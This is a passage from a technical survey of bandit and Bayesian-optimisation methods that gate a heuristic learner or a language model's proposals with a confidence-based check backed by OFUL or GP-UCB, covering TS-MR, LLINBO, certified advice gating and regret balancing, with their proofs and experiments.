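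loss ≤ (1 + ι − τ)β‖x\*‖ + (1 + ι + τ)β‖x̃‖.

The potential lemma limits the sum of ‖x̃‖² over the actions played, but it says nothing about ‖x\*‖, since the algorithm may never play x\*. Luo and Bayati therefore define the uncertainty ratio α_t = ‖x\*‖/‖x̃‖ and the regret proxy

μ_t = α_t(1 + ι − τ) + 1 + ι + τ,

so that the loss in round t is at most μ_t·β‖x̃‖. Their Theorem 1 then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the potential lemma. With probability at least 1 − δ,

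R(T) ≤ β·√( 2d·log(1 + T/λ)·(μ₁² + … + μ_T²) ),

where β is the radius at the end of the run.

| Algorithm | ι | τ | Regret proxy | Largest α for a proxy of at most 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFUL | 0 | 1 | 2 | any |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | α + 1 | 7 |
| Thompson sampling with ι = 1 | 1 | 0 | 2α + 2 | 3 |
| TS-Freq in 50 dimensions | about 7 | 0 | about 8α + 8 | none |

A high ratio means that the algorithm plays an action whose reward it has estimated precisely, while the best action may be one whose reward it has estimated poorly. In the earlier two-arm example, greedy had tried the better arm once and the worse arm about 5,000 times. With λ = 1, the ratio is √(5001/2) ≈ 50, so greedy's proxy is 51, compared with OFUL's 2.

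### Computing the ratio without knowing the best action

The ratio depends on x\*, which the learner doesn't know. But the learner can find the largest ‖x‖ among all actions that could be best for some θ in the confidence ellipsoid, and divide it by the smallest ‖x‖ among the actions the heuristic might play. The result, α̂, is an upper bound on α_t.

Luo and Bayati derive a formula for α̂ when the action set consists of all vectors of length 1. The best action for a parameter θ is then θ divided by its length, so the set of possibly best actions is the ellipsoid's projection onto the unit sphere. This projection has no simple description, but bounding its members' V-inverse norms takes only two steps.

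The first step bounds xᵀVx, which measures how much data the learner has in direction x. Write Q = θ̂ᵀVθ̂ and let |·| denote ordinary length. If Q < β², the ellipsoid contains the origin, so every direction could be best. Otherwise, a ray from the origin in direction x meets the ellipsoid only if some s > 0 satisfies

s²·xᵀVx − 2s·xᵀVθ̂ + Q − β² ≤ 0.

This quadratic has a solution only if (xᵀVθ̂)² ≥ xᵀVx·(Q − β²). The left side is at most |Vθ̂|², so xᵀVx is at most M = |Vθ̂|²/(Q − β²).

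For the lower bound, note that the ray enters and leaves the ellipsoid at two values of s whose product is (Q − β²)/xᵀVx. The square root of this product lies between them, so it also gives a point in the ellipsoid. No point of the ellipsoid is farther from the origin than |θ̂| + β/√λ_d, where λ_d is the smallest eigenvalue of V. Therefore

xᵀVx ≥ m = (Q − β²) / (|θ̂| + β/√λ_d)².

The second step converts this range into a range for ‖x‖² = xᵀV⁻¹x. Let λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the eigenvalues of V, and let a₁, …, a_d be the squared components of x along the corresponding eigenvectors, which add up to 1. Then

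xᵀVx = a₁λ₁ + … + a_dλ_d and ‖x‖² = a₁/λ₁ + … + a_d/λ_d.

The point with these two coordinates is a weighted average of points on the curve 1/λ. The curve is convex, so the average lies on or below the chord between the two extreme eigenvalues and on or above the chords between neighbouring ones. If xᵀVx is at least m, the upper chord gives

‖x‖² ≤ 1/λ₁ + 1/λ_d − m/(λ₁λ_d).

The lower bound has the same form, with M in place of m and the two eigenvalues on either side of M in place of the smallest and largest. M uses ιβ instead of β because the lower bound concerns the actions the heuristic might play. If M exceeds λ₁, the lower bound is 1/λ₁.

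### The switching rule and its guarantee

The rule does the following in every round:

1. Compute α̂ from V, θ̂ and β.
2. Compute the proxy's upper bound, which is α̂(1 + ι) + 1 + ι for greedy or Thompson sampling.
3. If this is at most the threshold μ, play the heuristic's action. Otherwise play OFUL's.
4. Add the action and its reward to the data that both algorithms use.

Every round's proxy is then at most max{μ, 2}, so Theorem 1 gives a regret bound of order max{μ, 2}·d√T, up to logarithms. For any constant threshold μ, this is a no-harm guarantee. It doesn't require diverse contexts or rare near-ties, which Greedy-First's analysis assumes. The main computation is an eigendecomposition of V, which the learner can update efficiently because each round adds only one xxᵀ to V.

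The regret bound is proportional to the threshold. It is four times OFUL's bound at a threshold of 8 and six times at 12. For the ten-dimensional problem in the first section, OFUL's bound after a million rounds was about 440,000. A threshold of 8 therefore gives a bound of about 1.8 million, just under the maximum possible regret of two million, and a threshold of 12 gives a bound above that maximum. The bound computed from the actual proxies may be lower, because Theorem 1 sums their squares and most may be well below the threshold.

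Greedy on the unit circle shows why the check is necessary. After the first action x₁, all the data lie along x₁, so θ̂ points along x₁ or −x₁. Greedy then plays only those two actions forever, and its regret is linear unless θ\* lies on the same line. With λ = 1, the eigenvalues after t rounds are 1 + t and 1. While the ellipsoid contains the origin, α̂ = √(1 + t), which passes 7 after 49 rounds. With a threshold of 8, OFUL therefore acts in round 50. Its action is nearly perpendicular to the line, which raises the smaller eigenvalue to almost 2 and lowers α̂ to about 5 or less. Greedy then acts again, with an estimate that can now point off the line.

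This example also contradicts an explanation that Luo and Bayati offer for the success of the heuristics. They argue that α̂ tends to 1 if the estimate aligns with the direction that has the most data. In their first experiment, a measure of this alignment exceeded 0.9 early on and approached 1 for every algorithm. But when a greedy learner is stuck on its line, its estimate is perfectly aligned from the first round, and α̂ still grows like √t. Alignment makes the ratio small only if the ellipsoid is also narrow enough in the other directions.

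### A worked example, and a missing square root

Suppose V has eigenvalues 400 and 4. For a vector of length 1, ‖x‖ lies between 1/√400 = 0.05 and 1/√4 = 0.5, so α is at most 10 whatever the estimate is. The proxy is then at most 11 for greedy and 22 for Thompson sampling with ι = 1. If the rule used this crude bound with a threshold of 8, it would choose OFUL for the round in both cases.

The more precise formula also uses the estimate θ̂. Let θ̂ have length 1 and point in the well-explored direction, and let β = 2. The ellipsoid then extends 0.1 from θ̂ in that direction and 1 perpendicular to it, so the best action could be up to about 45 degrees from θ̂. The formula gives m = 99 and α̂ = 8.7. The proxies, 9.7 and 19.5, are still above the threshold.

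If more exploration raises the smaller eigenvalue to 40, the crude bound on α is 3.2 and the precise bound is 2.3. The corresponding proxies for Thompson sampling are 8.3 and 6.6, so Thompson sampling may act only under the precise formula, while Greedy may act under either.

Luo and Bayati's formula for m contains the term β/λ_d in both the ICLR 2025 version and the longer version with the proofs, but the ellipsoid's definition gives β/√λ_d. Their proof assumes λ > 1, so λ_d is also above 1 and the printed term is always too small. This makes m too large and α̂ too small.

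The error can be large enough to change the rule's decision. Eigenvalues of 10,000 and 100 with β = 10 give the same ellipsoid as eigenvalues of 400 and 4 with β = 2, so the largest possible ratio is 7.1 in both cases. The corrected formula gives 8.7 for both. The printed formula gives 7.5 in the second case but only 4.4 in the first, which is well below the ratio it should bound. With a threshold of 8, the rule would let greedy act in the first case because the computed proxy is 5.4, although the true proxy could be 8.1. The regret guarantee therefore does not follow from the printed formula, but restoring the square root repairs the proof without further changes.

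### Experiments

Luo and Bayati ran three simulated problems 100 times each, comparing the two rules with plain greedy, plain Thompson sampling, TS-Freq and OFUL.

The first problem has 50 dimensions, a parameter of length 10, and 100 new random actions of length 1 each round. With a threshold of 8, both rules did well, as did every other algorithm except TS-Freq, whose wide posterior made it explore too much.

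The second problem is the ten-arm block construction from the first section, with random contexts and a parameter of length 70. Greedy did poorly because it explored some arms too little. Greedy-MR, with a threshold of 12, had lower regret than both greedy and OFUL. A switching rule can thus do better than either of its components, because a little early exploration corrects greedy's mistakes and playing greedily afterwards avoids OFUL's continued exploration.

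The third problem is a 30-dimensional version of the wrong-prior example with m = 10. Thompson sampling and greedy both had linear regret, while TS-MR and Greedy-MR, again with a threshold of 12, had sublinear regret.

The experiments on real data used three OpenML classification datasets: Cardiotocography, JapaneseVowels and Segment. Arms and rewards were defined as in Bastani and colleagues' tests on patient data, with normal noise added to the rewards. On average over 100 runs, OFUL and TS-Freq did poorly on all three datasets, while greedy, Thompson sampling and both switching rules did well. Bastani and colleagues had found that greedy got stuck on cardiotocography data, so its success here may depend on details such as the added noise or the regularisation.

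In both the simulations and the real datasets, the rules used OFUL mostly in the early rounds and little afterwards. This fits the formula, in which α̂ falls as the data cover more directions. The real datasets show that the rules do little harm where the heuristics already work. The evidence that the rules prevent failures comes from the second and third simulated problems, and the third was constructed to make Thompson sampling fail.

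### Finite sets of actions

The formula above applies only to the full sphere. All six experiments have finitely many actions, and Luo and Bayati give a separate bound for that case. An action could still be best if its upper limit, ⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β‖x‖, is at least as high as every action's lower limit, ⟨x, θ̂⟩ − β‖x‖. The numerator of α̂ is the largest ‖x‖ among these actions. The denominator is the smallest ‖x‖ among the actions the heuristic might play, which are those that pass the same test with ιβ in place of β. For greedy, the only such action is the one with the highest estimate.

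The pseudocode for TS-MR and Greedy-MR nevertheless uses the sphere formula. The guarantee applies to the experiments only if Luo and Bayati ran them with the finite-action bound.

In the wrong-prior example, the zero vector has ‖x‖ = 0, so the finite-action bound makes α̂ infinite whenever the heuristic might play that vector and another action could still be best. OFUL then chooses the action, and it plays the zero vector only if no other action's upper limit is above 0. The bound also avoids Greedy-First's false alarm over arms that are never best, because an arm stops affecting α̂ once its upper limit falls below another arm's lower limit, however rarely the learner plays it.

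Computing the bound requires ‖x‖ for every action, which is slow for large action sets and impossible for most continuous ones. OFUL uses the same norms to choose its action, so in a finite problem the rule saves little computation over OFUL. On the sphere, OFUL only needs to find the longest vector in the ellipsoid, which is a one-dimensional search given the eigendecomposition. In both settings, the main reason to prefer the heuristic is therefore its lower regret.

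### Choosing the threshold

Luo and Bayati recommend a threshold between 8 and 12. They varied it on the ten-arm contextual problem and on the Segment data. The rules behaved like OFUL at low values and like the plain heuristics at high values, while performance changed little across moderate values. They suggest raising the threshold if OFUL chooses a large share of the actions throughout, and lowering it if OFUL chooses hardly any at the start.

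The same threshold is stricter for Thompson sampling than for greedy, as the table above shows. Since α̂ is never below 1, the proxy of Thompson sampling is at least 2(1 + ι). With any threshold below this minimum, TS-MR is identical to OFUL. The minimum is 4 for ι = 1 and about 16 for the wide posterior of TS-Freq in 50 dimensions, which is above the recommended range for the threshold.

### What happens if β or the model is wrong

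If the noise scale σ or the length limit S in the formula for β is too low, the ellipsoid may exclude the true parameter, and then neither the proxy nor OFUL's bound is reliable. If either is too high, the rule gives more rounds to OFUL, and OFUL explores more than necessary. In the contextual simulation the parameter has length 70, so with λ = 1 the term √λ·S would add 70 to β.

A non-linear reward is harder to notice. The ellipsoid still shrinks as data accumulate, but it shrinks around a linear approximation of the reward, so the proxy can fall to its minimum while the estimates remain wrong. The heuristic learner then stays in control. Switching to OFUL would not restore the guarantee either, because OFUL relies on the same linear model.

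### Curved action sets

Later work shows that Thompson sampling on the sphere does not need the monitor to guarantee the order of its regret. In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) prove that Thompson sampling has regret of order d√T, up to logarithms, without widening the posterior, if the boundary of the action set is curved everywhere and has no corners. The unit ball meets this condition, and its best action always lies on its surface, so the result applies to the sphere too.

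On a curved action set, a small change in the sampled parameter produces a small change in the action. Even draws that aren't optimistic therefore provide data in new directions, and a slightly wrong direction adds little regret. The examples in which Thompson sampling has linear regret contain what Abeille and colleagues call a trap arm, such as the zero vector, which loses reward but provides no information.

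Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, extend the idea to OFUL with too small a bonus. If the algorithm uses a fixed width w > 0 in place of β, its regret on the unit ball is at most of order

((w² + β²)/w)·√(dT),

up to very slowly growing factors. A width of β/10 makes this about five times larger than the usual width does, but regret remains sublinear even though the ellipsoid may exclude the true parameter. An underestimated β is therefore less dangerous for the backup on a ball than the general theory suggests.

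The bound goes to infinity as w approaches 0, the greedy case. The greedy learner stuck on its line shows that curvature alone isn't enough, so greedy still needs either a monitor or a small bonus. On sets with corners, even a small bonus may not be enough. Ben Yahmed and colleagues construct a polygon on which every sufficiently small width leads to linear regret with constant probability. Most practical problems have finite action sets, which have no curvature, so these results do not replace TS-MR there.

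### Testing the proposed action

An earlier version of the paper notes that α̂ would be tighter if its denominator were the norm of the selected action. TS-MR does not use this improvement, because it computes the bound before choosing an action.

The regret proof doesn't require that order. The learner could draw θ̃, find the corresponding action x̃, and compute α̂ with ‖x̃‖ in the denominator. It would then play x̃ if α̂ is low enough and OFUL's action otherwise. In either case the loss is at most max{μ, 2}·β times the norm of the action played, which is enough for the proof. This change has almost no downside for greedy, because the data determine its action in advance. For Thompson sampling it would change the distribution of actions, because draws that lead to little-explored actions have a larger ‖x̃‖ and pass the check more easily.

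Testing individual actions also suits learners outside the POFUL family. For example, a language model that proposes actions has no pivot and no known ι, so a monitor has to test each proposed action directly.

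## LLINBO: a statistical model that accepts or rejects a language model's proposals

LLINBO ("LLM-in-the-loop Bayesian optimisation") is a set of three rules for searches in which a language model proposes what to try next, such as the settings of a 3D printer. The language model is the heuristic learner, and the backup is GP-UCB, an optimistic algorithm that fits a statistical model to the results so far. *LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) proves that all three rules keep the order of GP-UCB's regret bound even if the proposals are useless or malicious, though one rule does so only up to logarithmic factors.

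### Why use a language model, and how it fails

Most bandit algorithms start with no information about which action is good. A language model may already have some from its training text, for instance that a cooler nozzle leaves fewer stray strands of plastic on a 3D print. It can also read contexts written as text, such as customer complaints. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists text representations, prior knowledge and reward predictions among the uses of language models in bandit algorithms.

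The language model's main weakness is that it is hard to get reliable uncertainty estimates from it. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, asked a model the same question several times and used the spread of its answers to estimate uncertainty. This worked well when rewards depended on the meaning of a text. But they found that ordinary bandit algorithms, given the texts as numerical vectors, often did as well or better at a fraction of the cost.

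A language model without a usable measure of uncertainty may stop exploring too early. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most of the set-ups tested, many runs never chose the best arm again after a few early rounds, which the paper calls a suffix failure. Three set-ups with GPT-4 avoided this, but in two of them the model kept choosing all arms about equally often.

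Training a language model on bandit problems raises its average reward, but the model can still neglect the best arm. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on runs of 50 rounds with five arms and tested them on runs of 300. The best model was rewarded during training whenever it chose the same arm as a UCB algorithm. In testing, it earned an average of 1.05 per round, compared with 1.04 for UCB and 0.79 for the untrained model. But it never chose the best arm after round 150 in 9.4% of runs, compared with 4.7% for UCB and 0% for the untrained model. These percentages represent six, three and zero runs out of 64, so the difference from UCB could be chance.

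But the formula the trained model wrote in its reasoning makes such failures likely. UCB adds a bonus proportional to √(log t / n) to an arm with n plays, so a neglected arm's bonus grows with the round number t. The trained model used √(log(n + 1) / n), which doesn't change until the model plays the arm again. The model may therefore never return to an arm that starts poorly, as can happen under greedy choice.

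Prior knowledge can also mislead a language model. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested three models on three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. They named the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either correctly or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. In a clothing-recommendation version, the swap raised OLMo-3.1-32B's regret from 0% to 100% of the maximum, and Qwen3-32B's from 1% to 90%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose only from 15% to 22%, but misleading product descriptions raised it from 7% to 56%. UCB1, which doesn't read the names, had a regret of 15%. Each condition had only ten runs, but the largest effects are unlikely to be due to chance.

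### Gaussian processes and GP-UCB

Bayesian optimisation is a way of maximising an unknown function f when each evaluation is expensive. In bandit terms, each setting x is an action and its noisy result is the reward. There may be infinitely many settings, so the learner must assume that similar settings give similar results. A Gaussian process expresses this assumption through a kernel k(x, x′), which is 1 for identical settings and close to 0 for very different ones. Given results y at the settings tried so far, it has a mean and a variance for f at every x:

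μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

The matrix K contains the kernel values between the tried settings, and the vector k(x) contains those between x and each tried setting. Suppose only one setting has been tried, its result was 1, and λ = 1. A setting with similarity 0.8 to the tried one then has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation σ(x) of 0.82. A setting with similarity 0 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

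GP-UCB, which Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, plays the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, μ(x) + β_tσ(x). It resembles OFUL, with σ(x) in the role of the V-inverse norm. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, f(x) is within β_tσ(x) of μ(x) for all settings and all rounds at once, if

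β_t = B + s√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

Here B bounds the norm of f, which measures how rough f is relative to the kernel, and s is the scale of the noise. The maximum information gain γ is the most that the evaluations so far could have revealed about f. If γ_T is its value after T rounds, then for any sequence of settings

σ(x₁) + … + σ(x_T) ≤ √(4(T + 2)γ_T).

GP-UCB loses at most 2β_tσ(x) per round, by the same argument as for OFUL. Its total regret is therefore at most 2β_T√(4(T + 2)γ_T), which is of order γ_T√T. With a linear kernel, γ_T is of order d·log T, so the bound matches OFUL's d√T up to logarithmic factors.

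As with OFUL, both bounds hold whoever chose the settings, so GP-UCB can use data from a language model's proposals without losing its guarantee.

### Transient: a schedule fixed in advance

The simplest rule, Transient, plays GP-UCB's choice in round t with probability p_t and the language model's proposal otherwise, with no monitor. Chang and colleagues mostly use p_t = min(t²/T, 1), so only GP-UCB acts from round √T onwards. In a run of 100 rounds, the language model can act in the first nine and does so about six times on average.

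Since f lies between −B and B, each of these rounds loses at most 2B, and together they add at most 2B√T to GP-UCB's bound. Transient needs few queries to the language model, but it gives the model the same number of rounds however good or bad its proposals are.

### Justify: a test of each proposal

Justify is a per-round switch with a monitor. It accepts a proposed setting if that setting's upper confidence bound is less than ψ_t below the highest upper confidence bound of any setting, and otherwise plays GP-UCB's choice. The tolerance ψ_t is unrelated to the thinness coefficient ψ. Justify runs this test before acting, as TS-MR does with its regret proxy, but Justify tests the proposed setting itself.

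Suppose β_t = 2, the highest upper bound is 1.0 and the tolerance is 0.1. A proposal with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.02 has an upper bound of 0.94 and passes. A proposal with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.47 has an upper bound of 0.99 and also passes. Its predicted result is poor but so uncertain that the trial would be informative. A proposal with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.05 has an upper bound of 0.8 and fails, because its predicted result is neither good enough nor uncertain enough.

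To derive the guarantee, let x\* be the best setting, x_GP GP-UCB's choice and x the setting that Justify plays. If the confidence bounds hold, then

f(x\*) ≤ μ(x\*) + β_tσ(x\*)
≤ μ(x_GP) + β_tσ(x_GP)
≤ μ(x) + β_tσ(x) + ψ_t
≤ f(x) + 2β_tσ(x) + ψ_t.

The steps are those of OFUL's proof, except for the third, which holds because x either passed the test or is x_GP itself. The loss in the round is thus at most 2β_tσ(x) + ψ_t, which is the exposure. Since β_t never decreases, adding up the rounds gives

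R(T) ≤ 2β_T√(4(T + 2)γ_T) + ψ₁ + … + ψ_T.

If the tolerances add up to at most order √T, the order of GP-UCB's regret bound doesn't change. The proof of this no-harm guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the proposals.

Both ψ0/t and ψ0/√t meet the condition. With ψ0 = 1 and 100 rounds, ψ0/t adds about 5.2 to the regret bound and ψ0/√t adds about 18.6. For comparison, GP-UCB's part of the bound is at least 60 if B = 1. In round 50 the tolerances are 0.02 and 0.14, so ψ0/√t leaves the language model much more freedom in later rounds. Chang and colleagues use the stricter ψ0/t and set ψ0 to the statistical model's largest variance after the initial evaluations.

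The test behind this guarantee also produces false alarms. Suppose the language model proposes the true optimum in every round. After several trials, the standard deviation there is small, while some untested settings still have higher upper bounds. Once the highest of these exceeds the optimum's upper bound by more than ψ_t, Justify rejects the optimum and explores. The tolerance ψ_t shrinks on a fixed schedule, regardless of how good the language model's earlier proposals were.

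As with TS-MR, the monitor and the backup rely on the same model, so neither is reliable if the kernel is wrong or B is too low.

### Constrained: changing the statistical model

Constrained uses the proposal as a hint about where f might be high. Let κ be the highest mean μ(x) of any setting. In each round, the rule takes these steps:

1. Draw S_t possible values of f at the proposed setting from the Gaussian process.
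2. Keep only the values above κ.
3. For each kept value, refit the model as if that value were a real result.
4. Average the refitted models and play the setting with the highest upper confidence bound.

If no value exceeds κ, GP-UCB chooses the setting. Otherwise, the average model has a higher mean around the proposal and may select a setting near it rather than the proposal itself, so a roughly correct proposal can still help.

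Invented results are dangerous if they stay in the data. *AutoAdapt* (2026), which also mixes language-model estimates with real evaluations, notes that a fixed, uncorrected bias in those estimates would add regret proportional to T. Constrained discards its invented values after each round, and its proof more than doubles β_t to cover the error these values cause within the round. The resulting regret bound has the same order as GP-UCB's, up to logarithmic factors.

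The number of draws determines how strict the rule is. If a proposal's mean is three standard deviations below κ, each draw has a chance of about 0.00135 of exceeding κ. At least one of 10,000 draws almost certainly will, but with 100 draws the chance is about 13%. Chang and colleagues use 10,000/t² draws, rounded up, so even a very unpromising proposal influences the first round but rarely has any effect after the tenth.

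Other methods use the language model differently. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) raises the statistical model's expected values in regions that the language model suggests. If the suggested regions are unreasonable, the norm bound B increases, and so does the regret bound. *LABO* (2026) treats the language model's predictions as experiments that take few resources but may be inaccurate, and proves sublinear regret under additional assumptions.

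### Results on test functions and tuning tasks

In their main experiments, Chang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo for the proposals. They compared the three rules with GP-UCB and with two methods that rely on the language model alone. LLAMBO prompts the model for candidate settings and predictions of their results, while LLAMBO-light prompts it only for the next setting.

The first set of tasks was six standard test functions: Levy, Rastrigin, Branin and Bukin in two dimensions, Hartmann in four and Ackley in six. Each run had ten evaluations per dimension. The second set involved tuning three kinds of regression model on two simulated datasets, with five evaluations per dimension. Over ten repetitions, the three rules did better than the other methods on almost all tasks. Their lead was largest early and shrank as data accumulated. The methods without a statistical model often stopped improving.

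Part of the early lead came from the starting data, since the rules began with points that the language model had suggested and GP-UCB began with random ones. An experiment in an appendix removes this difference by adding a version of GP-UCB that starts from the language model's points. It uses the newer GPT-5 mini and three functions with six to eight dimensions, with 50 repetitions. Transient and Constrained had lower regret than this version of GP-UCB throughout, and Justify did at least as well as that version. This is the best evidence that the proposals help after the start. GPT-5 mini alone, unlike GPT-3.5-Turbo, was roughly as good as GP-UCB.

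The source of the benefit is less clear. On one tuning task, Chang and colleagues removed the problem description from the prompt and left only the past results. Transient's average improvement over its starting point fell from 5.5% to 4.0%, while the improvements for Justify and Constrained hardly changed. Chang and colleagues take this stability as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the language model's background knowledge contributed little to those two rules.

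A stress test replaced the language model's proposals with random points on the six-dimensional Ackley and Hartmann functions and the eight-dimensional Levy function. Transient and Constrained kept improving and generally beat random search, while Justify was more conservative. Random points are a mild test because they spread the data over the whole space, whereas a language model with a suffix failure would keep proposing points in the same poor region.

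The rules take longer than GP-UCB, mainly because of the queries:

| Method | Seconds per run, Rastrigin | Seconds per run, random-forest tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GP-UCB | 12 | 49 |
| Transient | 93 | 278 |
| LLAMBO-light | 144 | 432 |
| Justify | 167 | 668 |
| Constrained | 197 | 719 |
| LLAMBO | 907 | 3,628 |

An extra 11 minutes matters little if each evaluation takes hours, as it did in a trial on a desktop 3D printer. Chang and colleagues tried to reduce stringing, the stray strands between parts of a print, by adjusting five settings over ten rounds. They tested only Transient, with p_t = 1 − 1/t, against GP-UCB, LLAMBO and LLAMBO-light. Transient almost eliminated stringing by the last print and finished ahead of the others. But each method was run only once, and the language-model methods started from better settings, so the trial shows only that the rule works in practice.

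### What separates the experiments from the theorem

The experiments plot best-so-far regret, the difference between the optimum and the best result found so far. The theorem bounds cumulative regret, which adds up the regret from every evaluation. A method that tries nine terrible settings and one excellent one has low best-so-far regret but high cumulative regret. The theorem also indirectly bounds best-so-far regret, which can't exceed the average regret R(T)/T, but this bound is still loose after 20 to 60 evaluations. The plots therefore don't show whether the language model's proposals increased cumulative regret.

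Chang and colleagues also replaced the theorem's β_t with √(2·log(tDπ²/0.6)), where D is the number of dimensions. This value is about 3.6 after 20 rounds in two dimensions, and it does not depend on B, the noise or the information gain. The confidence bounds in the proof may not hold with it, so the guarantee doesn't cover the algorithms in the experiments.

The regret bound is also uninformative in higher dimensions for the kernel used in the experiments, a Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2. The best known bound on γ_T for this kernel grows like T^(D/(D+5)) in D dimensions, up to logarithms, so the regret bound γ_T√T is sublinear only in fewer than five dimensions. For the six-dimensional Ackley function, it grows like T^1.05, which is faster than the maximum possible regret, so preserving the order of GP-UCB's bound guarantees nothing there. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) gives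 a sharper analysis of GP-UCB, which the LLINBO proofs don't use.

### Certified advice in reinforcement learning

In the problems so far, a language model's proposal affects one reward and the data collected. In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state of the environment, which affects later choices. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, September 2026) proposes a controller for this setting that decides separately whether to pay for advice and whether to follow it.

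Before a query, the controller predicts the possible answers and the action that it would take after each. It queries only if the expected gain, minus a margin for prediction error, is at least the price of the call. To decide whether to follow the advice, it uses lower and upper confidence bounds L and U on the long-term value of each action. It may follow advice a in state s only if

L(s, a) ≥ (highest U of any action in s) − ε.

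The best action's value is at most the highest U, so the advised action is at most ε worse. The controller also requires the advised action's estimated value to be at least that of the base algorithm's own choice.

This certificate is stricter than Justify, which compares the proposal's upper bound with the highest upper bound. In the earlier example, the proposal with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.02 has a lower bound of 0.86, so it passes if ε is at least 0.14. The uncertain proposal has a lower bound of −0.89 and would need an ε of 1.89. The certificate therefore rejects proposals that are worth trying mainly for what they would reveal, and it accepts few proposals of any kind early in learning, when all the bounds are wide.

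### Why the base algorithm's regret bound may not survive advice

An ordinary regret bound limits an algorithm's losses in the states it reaches through its own actions, with the data it collects there. Advice changes both the states and the data. Suppose a robot alone would always enter a building by the front door and soon learn its way from there. If an adviser keeps sending it through other doors, it must act in rooms about which it has no data. The original theorem doesn't bound its losses in those rooms, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold even if the advised steps are left out.

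Shihab and colleagues therefore assume a bound on the base algorithm's losses under the histories that the advice produces. They call this assumption intervention stability. Given that bound, the controller's regret is at most the base algorithm's share, plus the sum of the tolerances ε over the advised steps, plus a small term for the chance that the confidence bounds fail.

They prove the assumption for an optimistic base algorithm, which always picks the action with the highest U. Its loss in a step is at most U − L for that action. If this width is at most c/√n on the n-th visit to a given combination of state, action and time step, the widths add up to at most 2c√N over N visits. With M combinations and T steps in total, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the overall sum to 2c√(MT), whatever the order of the visits. GP-UCB can tolerate a language model's proposals for the same reason,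 because its uncertainty shrinks with every visit, whether or not GP-UCB chose it. For posterior sampling, the reinforcement-learning version of Thompson sampling, the usual proof doesn't establish this, and the assumption remains unproved.

On a small chain of states, the optimistic algorithm satisfied its bound in all 20 runs, but its cumulative loss grew roughly like T^0.98 with advice, compared with T^0.72 without it. An upper bound of order √T can hold while losses grow almost linearly if the run is too short for the bound to restrict them.

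The controller's practical benefit was small. On one simulated navigation task, advice from two Qwen2.5 models raised the average return from 0.093 to about 0.12 with about 80 queries. Asking at every step took 3,400 queries and lowered the return to under 0.06. On a second task, the controller brought no gain. The gain on the first task required an empirical error margin, because the margin with a formal guarantee was so wide that the controller never asked for advice.

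When Shihab and colleagues corrupted half of the advice, the certificate still accepted about 47% of the wrong actions and rejected about a third of the correct ones. Switching it off raised the return slightly. A simple schedule with the same number of queries, all early in each episode, did not differ significantly from the controller on either task. The experiments therefore give no evidence that a per-state test chooses better moments for advice than a fixed early schedule. Such a schedule is also the idea behind Transient.

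## Regret balancing: checking a learner's rewards against its promised bound

Regret balancing treats each learner as a black box. It records how often the learner has acted and how much reward it has earned, and compares this record with a regret bound stated in advance. It does not need the statistical model of the rewards that TS-MR and Justify use to bound the heuristic learner's regret. The version described here comes from *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020). It works for any number of learners, including neural networks in training, for which no confidence ellipsoid exists.

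Each learner i has a candidate regret bound R_i(n), a proposed limit on its regret over the first n rounds in which it acts, which may be false. A learner is well-specified if its regret stays within its bound throughout the run, and misspecified otherwise. The theory requires at least one well-specified learner, and the backup is that learner.

A heuristic has no proven regret bound, so its candidate bound is a guess. One way to get a reasonable guess is to take an algorithm with a proven bound and narrow its confidence set. OFUL's regret bound is proportional to the width β of its confidence ellipsoid, so running it with β/5 makes the bound a fifth as large, provided that the smaller ellipsoid still contains the true parameter. Because that isn't guaranteed, the narrow version is the heuristic learner and the standard version is the backup.

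### The balancing rule and the elimination test

In each round, the rule takes these steps:

1. Among the active learners, find the one with the smallest R_i(n_i), where n_i is the number of rounds in which learner i has acted.
2. Let that learner act, and give the reward to it alone.
3. Test every active learner, and eliminate those that fail.

Step 1 keeps the candidate bounds of all active learners within 1 of each other. If all M learners are well-specified, their total regret is therefore at most about M times the smallest bound.

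The test compares estimates of μ\*, the average reward of the best policy. Let U_i be the total reward that learner i has earned over n_i rounds, and Reg_i its regret so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward U_i/n_i differs from μ\* − Reg_i/n_i by at most w_i for every learner in every round, where w_i is of order √(log(M·log n_i/δ)/n_i).

Regret can't be negative, so every learner's record gives a lower limit on μ\*:

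μ\* ≥ U_i/n_i − w_i.

If learner i is well-specified, its regret is at most R_i(n_i), which also gives an upper limit:

μ\* ≤ U_i/n_i + R_i(n_i)/n_i + w_i.

The rule eliminates learner i if its upper limit is below the lower limit from some other learner j:

U_i/n_i + R_i(n_i)/n_i + w_i < U_j/n_j − w_j.

The two limits then contradict each other. The lower limit doesn't depend on any candidate bound, so learner i's bound must be false. A well-specified learner therefore can't fail the test as long as the margins hold.

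This argument requires μ\* to be the same for all learners, even though they act in different rounds, so the contexts must be independent draws from one distribution. Otherwise a learner might seem to perform poorly only because it acted in rounds where little reward was available. Pacchiano and colleagues give a separate version for linear bandits in which an adversary chooses the contexts.

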